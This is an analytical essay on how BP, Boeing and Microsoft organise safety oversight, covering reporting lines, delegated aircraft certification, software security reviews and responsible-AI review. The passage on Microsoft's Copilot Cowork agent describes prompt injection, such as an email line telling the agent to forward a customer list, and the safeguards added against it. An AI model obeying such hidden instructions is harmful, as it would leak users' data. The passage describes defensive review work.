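On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was hiring from the drilling company Transocean. Senior staff from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work.

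The presidential commission that investigated the spill listed a series of decisions that had increased the risk and saved time. One concerned centralisers, devices that hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six, although modelling by its cement contractor, Halliburton, had pointed to 21. The manager who turned down the extra ones believed they were the wrong type and might jam in the well, but he also complained that fitting them would take ten hours. It is unclear, perhaps even to him, whether he made the decision for engineering reasons or to save time.

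The commission concluded in 2011 that many such choices had saved the companies significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not". Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said earlier that he had not found anyone who consciously put money ahead of safety. A joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator named BP's cost- and time-saving decisions among the contributing causes. These findings are compatible because a delay has a known cost, while the added danger from skipping a step is small and uncertain each time, so people can keep choosing speed without feeling that they have traded away safety. The commission faulted BP for lacking a process that required someone to add up the risks as the plan for the well changed.

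Early in 2010, BP moved its drilling engineers out of the operations manager's reporting line and into one of their own. Three days before the blowout, that manager complained to his boss about last-minute changes and asked what authority he still had. Since the separation, he wrote, "I do not know what I can and can't do." The new reporting line may well have been the right idea, but BP introduced it in the middle of a difficult job without making clear who decided what.

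### Safety and Operational Risk

Bob Dudley replaced Hayward in October 2010. Days before taking over, he announced a new function called Safety and Operational Risk, or S&OR. Its head, Mark Bly, had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout and now reported directly to Dudley. S&OR set common standards and checked whether the businesses followed them. It also placed its own specialists in operating units such as refineries and drilling projects and gave them authority to intervene in technical work. Local managers remained responsible for running their operations safely.

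BP's public statements are less clear about who paid for the specialists. They also contain much more about leaks than about times when S&OR overruled a manager, though such cases would be the best evidence that it had real authority.

BP's count of its most serious leaks and fires, a better measure than the injury rate, fell steeply in the first years after 2010. This is encouraging, but BP compiled the count itself and was selling many oilfields and plants to pay for the spill, including the Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013. A company with fewer old refineries should have fewer leaks however it organises its safety staff.

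The head of S&OR left the executive team in 2020, when a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, broke up BP's main divisions and cut nearly 10,000 jobs. No one on the new team worked solely on safety. In September 2022 a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers. Liquid had again overflowed from a vessel into equipment that was not meant to hold it, while operators struggled with a large number of alarms.

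The timing of the Toledo fire proves little about whether the reorganisation was to blame. Toledo had the worst operator and contractor scores on production pressure in the 2006 survey, and it then spent ten years under S&OR. If the fire counts against BP's current arrangement at all, it also counts against S&OR.

### Does structure create culture?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many of these accidents, makes the fullest case for what BP did in 2010. In *Organising for Safety* (2019) he argues that companies waste effort trying to change how employees think. He defines culture as a set of shared practices, which follow what leaders measure, pay for and ask about. What leaders ask about depends on who reports to them and what earns a bonus. A safety engineer who reports only to the refinery manager depends on that manager to pass concerns on to head office in London.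 Hopkins therefore wants specialists in the business units to answer to a central function, whose head ranks close to the chief executive and has no production target.

Texas City supports this argument in one respect, because the process safety manager knew what was wrong, and under S&OR he would have had a boss with the standing and the duty to act on it.

The refinery's earlier history fits Hopkins's recommendation less well. Its capital spending fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, and Amoco owned it for most of that time. Amoco had the kind of central safety organisation that Hopkins recommends but still cut maintenance, so a reporting line to the top evidently does not help much when senior managers want the savings.

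The Baker Panel's survey raises another difficulty for Hopkins's theory. All five refineries had the same corporate structure and the same kind of performance contract, yet 13 per cent of operators at Cherry Point thought production came first, compared with 42 per cent at Toledo. BP had acquired four of the five through mergers, and each brought its own habits. Hopkins could answer that a decentralised company lets its sites develop different cultures, so structure explains the differences too. That is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both similar and different cultures would then support it.

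The period after 2010 is nearly useless as a test of BP's new safety structure, though it should be the best one, because too much else changed at the same time. BP replaced its chief executive within days of changing the structure. For his first three months, the new chief executive, Dudley, based operating staff's bonuses only on safety. BP also spent more on safety and, in 2012, agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter over the 11 deaths and to accept an outside monitor of its process safety. Any of these changes could have made managers more careful. S&OR also covered the whole company, so there was no comparable part of BP without it.

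In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the federal workplace safety regulator to require companies to evaluate how mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts affect safety. BP could have got a rough idea of how its new structure affected safety by introducing S&OR in one division a year before the others and using the same leak counts and survey questions in each. But it is hard to imagine a chief executive accepting that delay after Deepwater Horizon.

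## Boeing: company employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

About 1,000 employees on Boeing's payroll do part of their work on behalf of the US government. They check that the company's airliners meet safety rules, and their decisions count as those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, investigators asked how independent these employees were. Boeing has surveyed its certifiers several times about how often managers pressured them, whereas there is little in BP's public record on this for its embedded specialists.

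### How the FAA delegates certification

The FAA must approve the design of an American airliner before the manufacturer can sell it for use in the United States. Federal law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified people outside government, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a unit of its employees to make decisions on the FAA's behalf.

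Suppose Boeing wants to use a new material for a cabin panel. Its engineers write a plan that names the relevant fire-safety rule and the test that will show the panel meets it. The FAA then decides whether to review the panel itself or delegate the review to Boeing's unit. The FAA is supposed to review new or safety-critical designs itself and delegate familiar, low-risk ones. If it delegates the review, a certifier from the unit watches the test and reads the engineers' report. If she is satisfied, she signs a finding that the panel complies with the rule. Otherwise, the engineers have to do more work, which may delay the aircraft.

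A certifier has a narrow kind of stop authority, because Boeing needs either her signature or a decision from the FAA itself. When she makes a finding, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, according to *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's review that the FAA published in February 2024. Boeing must give her enough authority and keep her other duties from interfering with this work. But she also has an ordinary manager at Boeing, who influences her pay and career, and she may be one of the company's technical experts on the system she is judging.

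The FAA accepts this conflict of interest because it has too few staff to do the work itself, and because the people who know an aircraft's systems best usually work for the company that makes them. NASA's experience with Starliner shows how much oversight can suffer when the checker lacks that knowledge. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that more than 90 per cent of the work on airliner projects is routinely delegated, counted by certification plans and the items within them. With a share that high, the FAA seems unlikely to keep everything new or critical for itself.

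### What certifiers told Boeing in 2016

In November 2016, when work to certify the 737 MAX was at its height, Boeing asked its certifiers whether they had come under "undue pressure". More than 520 replied. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39 per cent (roughly 200 people) reported such pressure, and 80 per cent of those (about 160) said they had experienced it more than once. The committee sometimes writes that certifiers had experienced pressure and sometimes, more safely, that they believed they had.

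DeFazio and Larsen, the Democratic congressmen who led the investigation, told colleagues in a letter that 29 per cent of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead cited the 97 per cent who understood how to report it when he testified in 2019. Both figures can be right, but if nearly everyone already knew the procedure, more training in it would not have done much for the people who were afraid to use it.

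In their comments, certifiers mentioned heavy workloads and schedules, and the confusion of being both an expert for Boeing and a judge for the FAA. That confusion can arise without any manager intending it.

Bloomberg reported that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, so it doesn't measure how much pressure there was on the MAX in particular. The committee also looked only at Boeing's certifiers, and those at other manufacturers might have answered differently. A whistleblower gave Congress the results, which Boeing had not volunteered.

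There is evidence of pressure besides the survey. A settlement between Boeing and the FAA that took effect in 2016 barred the two most senior people in the certification unit from advocating for the company. The FAA had found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. The agency also sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on certifiers in June 2019 and March 2020, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Later in 2020 it proposed a $1.25 million fine over such allegations, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $1.2 million to settle allegations of pressure at its South Carolina factory.

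### What the inquiries connect to the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's main short-haul airliner. It fitted the 737, a 1960s design, with larger engines that made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, wrong readings from that sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

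Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator training would have taken time and cost airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. This gave employees a reason to play down MCAS. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes a 2013 email warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff described MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

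In 2015 a certifier raised the possibility that a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS, but the aircraft still went into service with that weakness. Business Jet Traveler describes a certifier who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but never passed them to the FAA. The committee found several such cases, and found that no rule required the certifiers to tell the FAA. According to government auditors, the FAA did not fully understand how MCAS worked until January 2019, three months after the first crash. A draft of the FAA's own review still concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

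The committee concluded that certifiers "were impaired from acting independently" on the MAX, and its leaders considered problems with delegation a key contributor to the crashes. There is clearer evidence that questions about MCAS were not acted on inside Boeing than that managers forced anyone to sign. Failing to act on questions is a slightly different failure from the one the 2016 survey measured. A certifier can be willing to speak up and still have no effect if she can only tell colleagues who want to keep the design.

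Telling the FAA might also not have been enough. The agency's senior managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In a survey of FAA staff, reported by a contractor in 2020, 56 per cent of those in the aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too great and was affecting safety.

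The inquiries disagree about how much difference a fuller review would have made. The FAA certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, so its review concentrated on what was new. Experts told a committee appointed by the transport secretary that treating the MAX as a new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect". The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, thought a fuller review might have revealed how MCAS interacted with the rest of the aircraft and its crew.

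### New reporting lines

Boeing announced the main changes in 2019. Engineers across the company would now report up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Many had previously reported to the heads of the aircraft programmes, who were responsible for cost and schedule. Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety organisation, whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. Like NASA after Columbia, Boeing gave the new post to someone from the old system, Beth Pasztor, who had led the certification unit during the MAX years.

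In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the administration of the certification unit from the design engineers and business units. It later grouped the certifiers with the heaviest regulatory workload under supervisors experienced in that work. BP took a similar approach after Deepwater Horizon. Boeing added an ombudsperson in 2022, and the FAA gave every certifier a named contact at the agency.

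That year Boeing hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to survey the certifiers. The table compares its results with those of the two earlier surveys. The numbers of replies for 2019 and 2022 are estimates based on the response rates.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Boeing | Boeing | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
| Replies | over 520 | about 600 | about 700 |
| Perceived pressure or interference | 39% | 40% or 44% | 14% |
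| Worried about consequences of reporting it | 29% | 37% | 24% |

Aviation Week puts the share of employees who perceived interference in 2019 at 40.1 per cent, while AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* puts it at 44 per cent. On either figure, the share had fallen by about two-thirds by 2022. The share who feared reporting interference fell by only about a third and was not far below its 2016 level.

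Some of the improvement may come from having a different surveyor and different questions. When the FAA surveyed a sample of the unit in mid-2021, 35 per cent raised concerns about whether their working environment supported their independence. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who founded Integrity Lab, said certifiers who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples. He also said about 20 per cent of staff at large multinationals typically fear retaliation, but that is a rather lenient standard for people who act for a safety regulator. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer who had worked with Boeing's certifiers, thought a quarter was "a terrible result".

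The FAA also had reservations, so in June 2022 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years instead of the usual five and asked for better protection of the certifying employees against interference.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress had ordered an outside review in 2020 (Koenig, 2024), and the panel began work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Its best-known finding was a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Executives described a "safety journey" with new programmes and policies, but many employees could not explain what these were for, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that they would last.

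The panel found that Boeing's new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation against certifiers, but that managers could still affect a certifier's salary and furlough ranking. The company supervisor with power over certifiers' pay and careers also took part in Boeing's yearly audit of how well they did their government work. Some certifiers said their managers' behaviour had changed, or that they themselves had been moved to work they hadn't asked for.

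The new reporting lines were only partly in effect. Some certifying engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed also described the old structure.

Boeing created an online portal called Speak Up for raising concerns, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. That may work well with a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone consistently recorded and followed up these conversations. A manager might also have to investigate a report from within their own reporting line.

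The panel asked for measurements showing whether Boeing's changes had helped certifiers make sound decisions, and Boeing provided none. It had counted the people who completed safety training but had not tested what they learned. In August 2023 Boeing changed the wording of its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", but this wording is weaker evidence of its priorities than executives' bonuses, which gave safety little weight. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual award for 2022.

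FAA managers were also part of the problem. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing reached agreements with those managers without consulting the certifier or the agency's own oversight team. The agreements overruled both, even though the certifier had done what the law required.

The panel relied mainly on interviews and rarely said how many people held a given view, so its report cannot show how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel included FAA employees, one of whom managed the office that oversees Boeing. Still, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing told Skift that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do" (*Boeing's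 Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*).

### The door plug and the return of delegated work

In June 2018, four months before the first MAX crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, wrote to the head of the 737 programme. He said that exhausted employees were bypassing procedures to keep up with the schedule, and recommended stopping the production line. He got a meeting more than five weeks later. Pierson recalls saying that the military would stop in such conditions, and being told that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing did not slow the line. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash.

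On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Nobody died. The expert panel was finishing its report at the time and did not investigate the accident.

The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2025, found that four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, but nobody had made the required record of its removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its procedure for recording such removals.

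This accident is weak evidence about pressure on certifiers. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, so its own inspectors were responsible for the final approval of this one. Boeing did not pay them, but they could not know that anyone had opened the plug because the record was missing, so more independence would not have helped them discover that the bolts were missing too.

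The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for another three years from June 2025. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, although the certifier had decided it did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, the pressure came after Boeing had reorganised the unit, trained its managers and reported a steep fall in interference.

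Later that month the FAA allowed Boeing to issue some airworthiness certificates again for the 737 MAX and the 787, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. This gives the FAA a comparison that BP never had, because the agency can check whether aircraft that Boeing's employees approved have more defects than those its own inspectors approved.

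## Microsoft: small central teams and safety specialists in product groups

Microsoft does not need government approval to release a new version of Windows or of Copilot, its AI assistant, so its pre-launch checks are mostly self-imposed. It has one set for software security, dating from 2002, and another for responsible AI, which it began in 2017. Both depend on a small central team, with specialists and part-time champions in the product groups. The security programme has the longer record, including a breach that outside investigators examined in detail.

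### Trustworthy Computing

In January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, emailed every employee about what he called Trustworthy Computing. Worms had spread across the internet through Microsoft's software over the previous year. When staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped normal work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers took training and searched the existing code for flaws.

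The search was expensive, and it missed a Windows flaw that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. The flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released that April, after the search. A single search also could not protect code written later. In 2004 Microsoft made a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), compulsory for most of its products.

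Under the SDL, a product team and a security adviser from the central group agree at the start of a project which flaws are too serious to ship. Microsoft calls this threshold the "bug bar", and the team may not lower it when the deadline is close. The engineers list the ways an attacker might abuse the design, then later run tools that search the code for known mistakes and feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks. A champion on the product team keeps track of the requirements but does not give the final approval.

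The adviser checks the product in a Final Security Review before release. If it falls short and the adviser and the product team cannot agree on a remedy, the adviser withholds approval, and the product cannot ship unless senior executives decide to accept the risk. Under this process, Ana's company in the invented example would have decided months earlier how many failures in 50 runs were too many, before anyone had a reason to blame the test software.

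Some evidence suggests that the process worked. Microsoft counted 66 publicly disclosed flaws in the first year of Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole SDL, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP. But these are Microsoft's own figures, and the number of disclosed flaws depends partly on how hard outsiders look for them.

In September 2014, during what was then its largest round of layoffs, Microsoft broke up the central Trustworthy Computing group. Some people lost their jobs. Most of the security engineers moved to the division that sold cloud services, and the policy staff joined the legal department. The SDL remained compulsory. The central specialists now reported to the same executive as the cloud teams whose work they checked, but they were still in a separate division from the Windows teams.

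### A key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers that investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

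The hackers had a stolen signing key. Microsoft's servers use such keys to issue tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, so anyone with a key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft created this key in 2016 for its consumer services and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key replacement for business customers, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual work and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for keys that were too old, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023. A separate flaw let tokens signed with a consumer key open business and government accounts as well.

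The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's security staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". It used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so customers with the ordinary licence could not have set up the same alert.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven reasons, including that Microsoft made a chain of avoidable errors, failed to detect the theft, and let an engineer from a company it had just bought connect a compromised laptop to its network. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a second group of hackers, which the US government has tied to Russian intelligence, had got into its corporate email.

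Another reason was that Microsoft was slow to correct a public statement about how the hackers had obtained the key. After investigating 46 theories, it announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a file left behind by a crashed system. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. For six months, customers believed that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got in. Microsoft told the Board the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed.

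The Board did not measure Microsoft's culture directly. It ran no staff survey, and inferred what people there valued from a series of decisions that it already knew had ended badly. Its best evidence is that other large cloud companies had controls that would have blocked or detected this kind of attack, though some of those companies compete with Microsoft and described their own controls to the Board. The most telling decision, which is revealing even without a comparison to other companies, was to stop replacing keys when doing so threatened reliability. For two years, Microsoft did not finish the automated system that would have resolved the conflict.

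The Board does not list the 2014 break-up among its seven reasons, and parts of the history are evidence against blaming it. Microsoft designed the consumer login system more than 20 years ago and replaced its keys by hand from the beginning, so this weakness existed throughout the central group's life too. The break-up may have contributed, since the failure was in the cloud business, where the specialists had lost the most independence. A strong central group might have objected in 2021 when the replacements stopped, but nothing the Board published shows that one would have, or that anyone in the dispersed teams was afraid to.

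The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of security culture themselves, publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

### Deputy security chiefs and bonuses

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, the month after the Board published its findings. That year it appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers for its product divisions and main security functions. They sit on a council led by the company-wide security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy. BP set up a similar structure after Deepwater Horizon, with specialists inside the businesses and a head at the centre. A deputy's independence depends on who sets the deputy's pay and whether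 the deputy can hold a release when the division's head wants to ship. Microsoft has said much less about these two points than about the appointments.

Microsoft also tied pay to security. Brad Smith, its president, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on their security work, as judged by a committee of the board of directors. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reports that every employee now has a security priority that counts in performance reviews. Changing these incentives is sensible, because overdue safety repairs piled up at BP's Texas City refinery after the company dropped them from the bonus formula. But an ordinary engineer is reviewed by a manager who also has features to deliver. If the engineer delays a feature to fix a flaw, the reward depends on that manager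 agreeing that the delay was worth it.

The progress figures are all Microsoft's own. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to completion and twelve at "significant progress". THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) put the total at 28 objectives in April 2025. If that total has not changed, the other ten have made less progress, or none that Microsoft considered worth reporting.

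Microsoft also publicises the size of the effort. Its *Securing our future* (2025) puts it at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, and a press release from Microsoft (2026) raised the number to 35,000. The company calls this the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the claim because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had for Trustworthy Computing, though it grants that the company seems sincere. The objection is a good one. Engineer-months measure input, and a fast-growing company can add many of them without giving up anything it wanted to release, whereas every employee could see what Microsoft gave up when it stopped Windows development for two months.

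Completed objectives are closer to what a customer cares about, but Microsoft chose the objectives and decides when it has met them. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patches had not fully fixed. One incident does not show that the initiative is failing, since the number of attacks also depends on the attackers' efforts. A second outside review would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes. The Cyber Safety Review Board will not conduct one, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

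### How an AI product gets reviewed

In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers who advised senior executives on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who helped to found it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules, called the Responsible AI Standard, and runs the reviews. Aether still provides technical expertise.

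Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the central office is connected to the product groups. In each division, a corporate vice-president is accountable for following the Standard, a division lead runs the work day to day, and champions help individual teams apply the rules. The vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A board committee receives regular reports. The AI Red Team, a group of professional testers who work independently of the product teams, attacks the riskiest products before release.

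For most products, an employee first answers a short factual questionnaire, and software then assigns the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. A champion may help the team prepare its test results and documents, and experts from outside the team then review them. The team must also notify the Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use". Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines this as a use that could seriously affect someone's legal position or chances in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify. Microsoft classes some other uses as "restricted" and bans some outright.

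Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with just over 1,300 in 2024. It also counts more than 450 sensitive-use cases in the latest period, out of about 1,900 since 2019. Over 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent involved systems built for a particular customer.

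Staff numbers are harder to find. In 2024 Microsoft said its responsible AI community had about 400 people, including part-time members, which is a small number for this many cases. Reviewers handle 2,500 cases a year, or about ten each working day, plus roughly two sensitive uses a day.

No team could examine each of these closely. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team responsible for every use of AI becomes a bottleneck, while one with a narrow remit misses risks elsewhere. Microsoft tries to avoid both problems by covering nearly everything and using the questionnaire to decide how much attention each case gets. It has added quality checks on the answers, but the people answering want to launch the product and know it better than anyone checking them. The FAA relies on Boeing in a similar way when it decides which parts of an aircraft to review itself.

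Copilot Cowork is a recent example of a product that went through sensitive-use review. It is an agent that works inside a company's Microsoft 365 account, where it can send emails, attach files and arrange meetings for a user. It qualified for the review because it acts without a person carrying out each step. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified the main dangers: users might get it to ignore its safety rules, it might produce harmful content or make mistakes, and it might follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document or web page. For example, an email to a sales manager could contain a line telling the agent to forward the customer list.

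The product team then ran its own tests for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can already access. It treats outside material as untrusted and warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception is convenient, but a user who begins with "reply to all of these for me" loses much of the protection. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and to everyone in June.

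The review clearly affected the work, since people outside the team chose which dangers it had to test for. Its strictness is harder to judge because Microsoft describes the test results only as "a higher degree of resistance", without giving the attack success rate or the level that would have been too high. Microsoft also does not say who could have stopped Cowork from launching. The old SDL was clearer on both points, with an agreed bug bar and an adviser who had to approve the release.

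Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. Smith has given one example, a California police force that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The total of 1,900 cases does not show how often review changed what Microsoft did. It would be more informative if Microsoft also published how many of those cases ended in a refusal, a delay or a substantial redesign.

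Some evidence also comes from after launch. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million records, found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, and fixed it. As with the stolen key, someone outside the company noticed the fault first. Outsiders will always find some faults, though, and a company that invites reports will receive more of them.

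### Do champions make products safer?

Champions are the cheapest part of Microsoft's arrangement and the part other companies most often copy. Several experts on the MIT Sloan Management Review panel recommended them, including Linda Leopold of H&M Group, who said champions convey that responsible AI is everyone's job. These recommendations are opinions, and the nearest thing to data comes from software security, where the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) project has surveyed companies since 2008. The first round covered nine companies, Microsoft among them, and recent rounds have covered more than a hundred.

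BSIMM's assessors interview a company's security staff and record which of more than 100 activities the company carries out, such as reviewing designs or training developers. More activities mean a higher score. In the surveys, central teams have generally had around one or two specialists per hundred developers, with a lower ratio at large companies. Companies with champions have also scored higher on average than those without.

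Companies with champions could easily score higher even if champions achieved nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have large security budgets and score 60, and the other 50 have small budgets and score 30. Champions make no difference to any company's score, but 40 of the companies with large budgets have them and only 10 of those with small budgets do. The companies with champions will then average 54 and those without will average 36, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from budgets. The age of a security programme could have the same effect, since an older programme has had more time both to recruit champions and to take up other activities.

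A more basic problem is that the score counts running a champions programme as an activity, so a company that appoints champions raises its score a little by definition. The score also measures what companies do rather than how often attackers get in, and the companies volunteer to take part, so they probably care more about security than most. The ratio of specialists to developers is no better as a target. It reflects what companies could afford or chose to spend, and a hundred developers working on a login system need more help than a hundred working on a game.

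Champions may well help a central team of 20 learn what several thousand engineers are doing, but the figures are compatible with a large benefit, a small one or none. Microsoft could find out more from its own records by checking whether product groups that had gained champions had fewer serious flaws after release than similar groups that did not yet have any.

### What happened to Ethics and Society

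Until 2023, Microsoft also had a group called Ethics and Society inside the organisation that built its AI products. Its engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams work out what the company's principles required of a particular design. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, one former member recalled that people would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies." The group invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone, and it wrote rules where the company had none.

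At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president in charge, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said there was "very very high" pressure from Scott and from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he would not, because "the pressures remain the same".

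Montgomery also told them that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work moving into individual product teams. Meta said much the same when it dispersed its own team in November 2023. The seven who stayed on Microsoft's team found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs.

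Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in the product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quotes the company's praise for the team's "trailblazing" work. The reply may be accurate, but it concerns headcount, and the departing employees were complaining about the loss of a particular skill. A division can hire ten people to document its products and still have nobody who can work with a designer to change them.

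The two sides also disagree about the group's last big warning, a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to make pictures from text. In tests, prompts with little more than an artist's name had produced images almost indistinguishable from that artist's own work. The memo suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace to sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool in response to the memo. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made milder changes than the memo suggested. In that case, the team was heard but overruled, which can happen under any structure.

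The team's place in the company probably mattered more to its survival than to its influence. It was close enough to the products to find the problem with artists' names by trying the tool, but it reported to an executive whose superiors were telling him to ship. The Office of Responsible AI, which was part of legal and corporate affairs under Smith, survived the same layoffs. Its work was also easier to defend, since regulators were beginning to ask for the kind of documents it produced. But Scott, whom Montgomery named as one of the two men behind the pressure to ship, now leads the Responsible AI Council with Smith, so the surviving structure still reports to someone with a strong interest in releasing the products.

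## Meta and Google: moving safety staff into product and policy divisions

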